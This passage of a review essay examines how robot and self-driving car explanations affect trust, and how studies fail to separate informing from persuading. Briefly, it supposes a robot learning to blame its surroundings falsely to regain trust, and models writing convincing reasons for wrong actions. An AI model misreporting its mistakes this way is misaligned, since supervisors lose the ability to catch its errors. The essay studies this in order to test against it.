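The medium affects all these drawbacks. Speech reaches someone who can't look, but it interrupts and then disappears. Text and displays let people look when they choose and check again later, but they don't help a blind walker, and a driver has to look away from the road to read them. Du and colleagues cite a study in which people rated a car with spoken explanations above cars that explained nothing. That comparison doesn't show whether the speech or the explanation raised the ratings.

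### When to stay silent

If a household robot makes 600 moves a day and spends five seconds explaining each one, it talks for 50 minutes. Its owner would learn nothing new from most of those explanations, and she might stop listening before an important one.

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested a more selective approach. Forty-one people aged 19 to 30 used virtual-reality headsets to ride in a simulated driverless car. On some rides, the car spoke immediately at every event. On others, fixed rules determined whether it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds, or said nothing. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, first for the car that spoke at every event and then for the selective car.

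| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective car | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66, 4.46 | 3.68, 1.49 | 4.71, 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37, 4.61 | 3.90, 1.63 | 3.85, 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Immediate | 6.05, 6.07 | 1.90, 2.46 | 5.88, 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Delayed | 4.17, 5.20 | 4.02, 2.56 | 3.98, 4.22 |
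| Blocked drop-off | Watching a video | Delayed | 4.05, 5.00 | 4.34, 2.51 | 5.10, 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.68, 5.20 | 4.39, 2.20 | 3.56, 2.44 |

Passengers found the delayed messages less interrupting and more appropriate, and did not rate them significantly less useful. Silence also reduced interruption, but passengers rated it less useful in all three cases and more appropriate only for the mild slowdown.

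The study therefore supports silence about trivial events more strongly than silence about visible ones. Passengers watching the road could see the pedestrian, yet silence was no more appropriate than speech. Some wanted a message because it "confirms that the car noticed the event too". When a car is silent, a passenger can't tell whether it missed the event or was designed not to mention something so obvious. A few words or a symbol on a display could show that the car detected the event, without a full explanation.

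Average trust was almost identical for the two cars (4.95 and 4.96), but people who already trusted automated vehicles rated the selective car much more favourably than others did (r = 0.79 for appropriateness). A quiet setting would therefore appeal most to people who already trust the car, including any who trust it too much.

Hamid and colleagues tried only one alternative for each event, so they can't say whether a delayed message about the pedestrian would have been better than silence. They also didn't measure what passengers remembered or how quickly they returned to what they had been doing.

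### Matching the explanation to the situation

| Situation | When to explain | What to give | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver is steering and the car is about to brake hard | Just before, if this doesn't delay braking | Action and reason in a few spoken words | Koo and colleagues for content, Du and colleagues for timing |
| A passenger is busy and the information will keep | At the next pause | The full message | Hamid and colleagues |
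| A passenger is busy and the event is trivial | Not at all, unless asked | Nothing | Hamid and colleagues |
| A passenger can see an important event | As it happens | A display of what the car has detected, or a brief acknowledgement | Kim and colleagues for the display; passengers' comments in Hamid and colleagues for the acknowledgement |
| A blind person is choosing a route | Before setting off | Spoken options with times and doors | Hayamizu and colleagues, with six raters |
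| An operator is supervising a distant robot | When its behaviour changes | A one-sentence reason as text, with comparisons on request | Judgement, partly based on Gavriilidis and colleagues |
| A robot is about to do something it can't undo | Early enough for a person to stop it | Action, reason and main alternative | Judgement |

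## Testing whether people trust the agent when they should

A well-timed, brief explanation can still lead someone to accept an agent's mistake. To test for this, a builder has to watch people accept or stop the agent's actions, including some that are wrong. Many studies only ask people how they feel about the agent, which is quicker but doesn't show whether their trust is deserved.

### Questionnaires, reliance and prediction

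Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, write that questionnaires are the most common measure of trust in robots because they are cheap, easy to repeat and well documented. The questions vary widely. Kasenberg and colleagues asked people whether they trusted their shopping robot's "ability to obey norms in a principled way". Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, asked how much people believed a robot could open a medicine bottle. Someone could reasonably rate a robot high on one question and low on the other.

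Reliance is behavior, such as accepting the agent's action, stopping it or taking over. Researchers often report compliance, the share of the agent's recommendations that people follow. Compliance is a poor measure of calibrated trust unless researchers count right and wrong recommendations separately.

Researchers can test a person's mental model of the agent by showing them a new situation and asking what the agent will do next. Someone who can predict the agent's next movement may still fail to foresee its mistakes, so a study should include questions about cases in which the agent fails.

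*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* recommends combining a trust questionnaire with a behavioural measure such as reliance or compliance.

### Satisfied users of a guide robot

Researchers may be tempted to measure satisfaction instead of appropriate trust because people can rate an explanation in seconds. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) measured both satisfaction and trust. Twelve people followed a four-legged robot along a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten were sighted and wore eye masks. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the robot's spoken messages, each at most eight words long.

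The researchers compared three versions. In the first, the model received information only about the obstacles the camera had detected, and the robot spoke every three seconds. In the second, the model also received the planned path. The third added a longer history of camera images, and the robot spoke every two seconds. Participants rated their trust and satisfaction from 1 to 5 after each walk.

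The two ratings had a correlation of 0.949, where 1 is perfect. Young and colleagues conclude that better explanations are critical for increasing trust. But the same people answered both sets of questions after the same walk, and the trust questions covered how well the robot communicated. The high correlation may therefore mean that both questionnaires measured one general impression of the robot.

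The type of explanation affected trust overall (p = 0.034), but the study doesn't show which difference between the versions was responsible. Average trust was 3.81 for the second version and 3.49 for the third, a gap that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.063). Those two versions also differ in how often the robot spoke, so even a clear gap would not show that the content mattered. The researchers predicted that people would trust both versions with the planned path more than the version without it, but the results don't establish this. No one rated a silent robot, so the study can't show whether explaining raised trust at all.

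The ratings also don't measure whether the trust was deserved. The robot sometimes announced turns that weren't there, and some participants had minor collisions with walls or beams that its object detector had missed. Yet both participants who were blind or visually impaired said the robot's definite way of speaking made it more trustworthy, and one said "it wasn't guessing". Eight words leave little room to express doubt, but a robot that sounded less sure when its detector was unreliable might have scored lower on both questionnaires and kept people safer.

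### One hundred actions

In this invented example, an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and a supervisor accepts or stops each one. Without explanations, the supervisor accepts 60 of the right actions and stops 10 of the wrong ones, making 70 correct decisions. The table compares this result with those for persuasive explanations, informative explanations, and a supervisor who accepts everything.

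| | Right actions accepted (of 80) | Wrong actions accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 60 | 10 | 70 | 25 points |
| Persuasive explanations | 76 | 18 | 78 | 5 points |
| Informative explanations | 64 | 6 | 78 | 50 points |
| Accepting everything | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0 points |

The gap is the acceptance rate for right actions minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Without explanations, it is 75% minus 50%, or 25 percentage points. The gap measures how well people tell right actions from wrong ones, while the number of correct decisions they make also depends on how often the agent is right.

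Persuasive explanations raised supervisors' correct decisions from 70 to 78 out of 100, a gain that a company could truthfully advertise. But supervisors would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every action without reading anything. The explanations also raised the number of the agent's mistakes that supervisors accepted from 10 to 18, and narrowed the gap between acceptance rates for correct and incorrect actions from 25 percentage points to 5.

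Supervisors would have produced the same result if they had ignored the explanations, judged each action as before, and then accepted a random four in five of the actions they had meant to stop. They would have stopped 20 right actions and 10 wrong ones, so they would have accepted 16 more right actions and 8 more wrong ones. The persuasive explanations therefore made people more willing to accept actions without helping them tell right actions from wrong ones.

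Reading the persuasive explanations is never the best option for supervisors. If letting a mistake through is more than twice as bad as stopping a good action, they do better without the explanations. If it is less than twice as bad, they do better by accepting every action.

With the informative explanations, supervisors also make 78 correct decisions, but they accept only six of the agent's mistakes. They accept 70 actions in total, the same number as without explanations, so a study that reported only compliance would find no effect.

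### Errors and empty messages

If the agent in a study is always right, people do best by accepting everything it does, and any message that makes them more compliant will look helpful. The agent therefore has to make mistakes, and people need a chance to stop them.

A good agent rarely makes mistakes, which makes testing difficult. If a robot makes one mistake in 1,000 moves, a participant would have to watch about 1,000 moves to see one. So researchers have to add mistakes, but people who see a mistake every few minutes will be more watchful than the robot's eventual owners. Testing two error rates would show how much this matters.

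A study also needs a control message that gives no information about the decision, such as "I have assessed the situation and chosen this action." Any message, whatever its content, takes time, draws attention to the agent, and may make the agent seem thoughtful. If the empty message raises acceptance as much as the real explanation, the stated reason didn't cause the increase. Kasenberg and colleagues gave one group vague answers that came close to such a control.

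### A scout with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, had people decide whether to rely on a robot that sometimes made mistakes. In their online simulation, a person and a robot searched a town for intelligence over three missions of eight buildings each. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous. The person then chose whether to put on protective gear, which took about 30 seconds. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to restart its search of the town.

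The researchers analysed results from 140 people, each of whom worked with one of six robots. Three robots were always right. The other three had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. One robot of each kind gave only its verdict. Another added how confident it was, as in "I am 78% confident about this assessment." The third added what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected.

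The table gives the results for the robots with the faulty camera. The last two rows are not in the paper. They are rough estimates based on its averages, and they assume that the robot was wrong in 16.7% of cases in every group, the error rate that Wang and colleagues report. A fatal mistake meant searching the town again, so some groups may have encountered more errors than others.

| | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor readings |
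|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 31 | 19 | 18 |
| Trust in its ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Followed when the robot was right (estimate) | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| Followed when the robot was wrong (estimate) | 57% | 28% | 34% |

Someone who always followed the faulty robot would have been right about 83% of the time. People who heard only its verdicts did worse, and people who heard explanations did better. The explanations are estimated to have made people follow good advice more often and bad advice less often. The estimated gap between those two rates grew from about 21 percentage points with verdicts alone to 68 when the explanations gave confidence levels and 58 when they gave sensor readings.

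Other measures would have been misleading on their own. The rise in compliance was not statistically significant, so compliance would not have shown the benefit. The trust ratings would have suggested that people trusted the faulty robot too much, because those who heard confidence levels trusted it almost as much as the perfect one (6.15 and 6.18). Wang and colleagues suggest that people rated the faulty robot highly because its explanations made it useful, and their decisions support this.

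The explanations worked because they changed when the robot was wrong. If the camera missed a gunman but the microphone picked up unfriendly conversation, the sensor readings visibly conflicted, and this conflict lowered the robot's confidence. A person could learn to put on the gear whenever the readings disagreed or the confidence fell below some level. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which people received an explanation before they began. That explanation served more or less as an "excuse" for an unreliable system and could not help anyone decide which advice to doubt.

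People again felt better informed than they were. They rated their understanding of the robot's decision-making at 5.51 when it gave confidence levels and 3.66 when it gave only verdicts, although they couldn't learn from a percentage how the robot reached its verdict. With confidence levels, they knew enough to avoid the gunmen, but not enough to tell an engineer that the camera needed repair.

With the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference. People followed 93.4% of its correct verdicts when it gave no explanation and 87.8% when it added confidence levels. That drop could be due to chance, but mentioning uncertainty can also make people reject good advice.

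The experiment did not compare the explanations with an empty message. Receiving an empty message might have made people pay more attention, but it couldn't have told them which buildings to doubt, so this effect is unlikely to account for the better decisions. The result is also limited to small groups of participants and a robot with one faulty part. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes a similar experiment with explanations that covered two or three sensors. With the faulty robot, people again made better decisions when the explanations were better.

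### Opening medicine bottles

Edmonds and colleagues studied a robot that opens medicine bottles with safety caps. It had learned from 64 human demonstrations, recorded with a glove that measures force. The robot combined a symbolic planner with a haptic model. The planner had learned which sequences of actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, open a bottle. The haptic model used the forces on the gripper to predict the next action.

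The researchers randomly divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched one video in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. One group saw only the videos. The second also saw a live display of the planner's steps, the third saw a live display of the forces, and the fourth saw both. The fifth group read a short text after each video that summarised why the robot had succeeded or failed. One text listed the key actions as pushing and twisting the cap three times each.

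People then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt with no explanations and predicted the robot's next action from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The averages come from the supplement by Edmonds and colleagues.

| Explanation | Trust (0–100) | Next action predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
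| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Planner's steps and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Planner's steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

The groups that saw the planner's steps trusted the robot more and predicted its behavior better. The text summary did not raise trust, but people who read it predicted the robot's behavior better than people given no explanation (p = 0.036). Edmonds and colleagues conclude that text summaries are not an effective way to gain trust. But the result is acceptable if the goal is calibrated trust, because people seem to have learned something about the robot without trusting it more, and they had just seen it fail half the time.

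The researchers compared all ten pairs of groups on each measure. Under a strict correction for ten comparisons, only the two gains in prediction from displays of the planner's steps would remain significant. The evidence that these displays teach people something is therefore stronger than the evidence that they raise trust, and the evidence that the text helps is tentative.

Some of the gain may also come from learning what the actions are called, because the planner display named each action as it happened and the test asked people to choose among action names. A control group that saw the name of each completed action, but not the plan, would show how much the plan itself helped.

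Edmonds and colleagues didn't compare the trust ratings with the robot's success rate, so we can't tell whether a rating of 82.6 was too high. They also asked people to predict the robot's movements but not its failures, and nobody could stop it. Someone who can predict that a robot will drop a glass should trust it less, yet the researchers treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust because they assume that people trust a predictable machine more.

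Choosing explanations by their effect on trust could also lead a builder to drop the display of forces, which did not significantly raise trust. Yet the forces were essential for bottles with complicated locks, because a camera can't show how hard the gripper is pushing.

### Wrong explanations for correct driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested what happens when only the explanation is wrong. They made simulated videos of an automated car in situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or an object falling from a vehicle ahead. Each video had three versions with identical driving. When the car braked for a pedestrian, it could give one of these explanations in speech and on its dashboard:

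- Accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- Wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- Wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

The 232 participants each watched all three versions of nine situations. The researchers later removed three of the 27 situations because the car had driven imperfectly in them, for example by speeding. The first three rows of the table are average ratings from 0 to 10, and the last is the share of answers in which people preferred to rely on the car rather than take control.

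| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

People lost confidence in the driving although the driving hadn't changed. They lost more when the car announced a manoeuvre that would have caused an accident than when it announced a harmless one.

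The effect on confidence that Kaufman and colleagues call surprising can be reasonable. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may misjudge how fast the person will move, and the mistake could matter next time. Whether people should rely on the car less depends on where the explanation comes from. In CW-Net, the planner chooses its path through the same concepts that the driver sees, so a wrong concept is a reason to trust the planner less. If a separate network writes the explanations, a wrong explanation may be unrelated to how well the car drives, and people will reject a good car because its explanations are bad.

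These ratings can't show whether people trusted the car when they should, because the car always drove correctly. No one watched a version without explanations, so the study also can't show whether an accurate explanation is better than none. Seeing the same scene three times with different explanations probably made the errors stand out more than they would on a real journey. The errors were also easy to spot, since anyone can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people without expertise tended to overlook errors in explanations and believe the system.

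The choice of scenes also affects such results. When the researchers accounted for both danger and difficulty, people were less willing to rely on the car in scenes they rated more dangerous, but more willing in scenes they rated harder to drive. A study that used only difficult manoeuvres at low speed could therefore overstate how much people would trust the car near a pedestrian.

### Regaining trust after a refusal

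People may also need an explanation when a robot doesn't do what they ask. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate for about 20 minutes. Some fires required both the player and the robot. Halfway through, the robot refused to come for 30 seconds because, unseen by the player, it was helping someone else out of the building. It told half the players "I'm busy" and told the others that it couldn't come right now because it first had to help someone evacuate.

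The game asked players nine times how much they trusted the robot, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | "I'm busy" | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Hearing the reason did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, which was 3.9 points without it and 3.2 points with it. By the end, players who had heard the reason trusted the robot about as much as before, while the other players' trust had not recovered, a significant difference (p = 0.026).

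A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, provides less support. Scores fell by 6.4 points in the group given no explanation and 5.8 points in the group given one. These falls are too similar to show that the explanation made a difference, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first was statistically significant.

In this case the robot had a good reason to refuse, so the players were right to trust it again. But they couldn't check the reason, and a robot that gave the same reason falsely might have regained just as much trust. The study didn't include such a robot. The messages also differed in length and politeness. A fairer control would have been "I can't come to help you right now, but I will come as soon as I can", which is polite but doesn't give the reason. The game also couldn't measure reliance, because players needed the robot for the shared fires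 whether they trusted it or not.

Webb and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert, which found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations as ways to repair trust. They also cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot strayed from the route it had been told to take. Blaming outside factors repaired trust better than the other explanations did. A robot rewarded for regaining trust could therefore learn to blame its surroundings, whatever the real cause of its mistake.

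Naderi and colleagues had a robot dog deliver bricks to 30 people and count the remaining stock. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People regained 44% of their lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. The robot did not say why it had failed or whether it would fail again.

### The evidence reviewed in 2021

Wallkötter and colleagues reviewed 32 papers on robots and simulated agents that explain themselves through words, movements, lights or images. They sorted the results by whether explanations increased trust, prevented failures or saved time. Some papers fall into more than one of these groups.

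| Outcome | Improved | No significant effect | Got worse | No statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9 papers | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Avoiding failures | 10 papers | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Speed | 3 papers | 4 | 0 | 2 |

They conclude that explanations clearly help simulated agents gain trust and can make failures less likely. They also found some evidence that explanations help physical robots gain trust. The results for speed were mixed, perhaps because people need time to take in the explanation.

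The first row counts higher trust as an improvement whether or not the agent deserved it. The review's definition of trust includes willingness to agree with a robot's decisions, so the supervisors who let through 18 of 20 mistakes would count as a success. The second row is better evidence for explanations, because fewer failures are an improvement whether or not trust changes. Most of the trust results came from self-reports, often on scales the researchers had made themselves, and Wallkötter and colleagues list objective measures of trust as an open question. There were no negative results, which may mean that explanations seldom do harm or that researchers tend not to publish studies that find it.

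### Informing people or only persuading them

The best evidence that explanations help comes from the faulty scout. People had something to lose, the robot made mistakes, and those who heard explanations made better decisions than they would have by always obeying it. Feeling better about the robot couldn't have produced this result, because people had to doubt it when it was wrong. The prediction tests also support this. People who had seen the bottle-opening robot's plan could predict its next action even after the display was gone, and the language-model explanations that Zhang and colleagues based on a decision tree also helped people predict what an agent would do.

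The argument that explanations persuade without informing rests on experiments that varied the agent's words but not its behaviour. In the Frogger studies, people were more confident in an agent whose rationales seemed to show foresight, although both agents made the same moves. Kaufman and colleagues found that incorrect explanations lowered people's opinion of good driving. If people judge driving partly by the explanations, convincing ones could presumably also hide bad driving. Trust partly returned after an apology that gave no information about the fault, and users of the guide robot took definite wording as a sign of competence.

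These findings are compatible. People seem to use whatever an explanation contains, so its content needs to change when the agent is wrong. The scout's messages changed because they reported the beliefs and sensor readings behind its verdict. A model trained on human rationales learns to write a good reason for any action, so its text may sound just as convincing when the action is a mistake.

A builder can test the explanations before recruiting participants. The builder collects equal numbers of right and wrong actions with their explanations, then trains a simple program to pick out the wrong ones, first from the scenes alone and then from the scenes and explanations together. If the explanations don't improve the program's accuracy, they probably contain little that would help a person catch mistakes, although they might still point to something in the scene that a person would have overlooked.

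To tell whether an agent's explanations inform people or only persuade them, researchers must include cases where the agent is wrong and measure something that persuasion alone can't improve.

| Study | Agent's mistakes | Compared with | What people did | Can it tell informing from persuading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Missed gunmen | Verdict without explanation | Chose whether to wear protective gear | Yes, for this task |
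| Edmonds and colleagues | One failed attempt shown | No explanation | Predicted the next action | Partly: people learned about the robot, but could not accept or stop its actions |
| Kaufman and colleagues | None in driving, only in explanations | Accurate explanation | Said whether they would rely on the car | No |
| Webb and colleagues | A justified refusal | "I'm busy" | Rated trust | No |
| Young and colleagues | Some false announcements and minor collisions | Other explanations | Rated trust and satisfaction | No |

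The only clear evidence that explanations help people trust an agent when they should comes from a 2016 test of a robot that filled in templates with its own probabilities and sensor readings. To repeat that test with an agent that writes its own reasons, a builder could give one group of supervisors the real explanations, a second group empty messages of the same length, and a third group nothing. All three groups would see the same right and wrong actions and could stop any of them. If the explanations are informative, the people who read them will stop more mistakes than either of the other groups without stopping more good actions. If the explanations are merely persuasive, those people will accept more of both.
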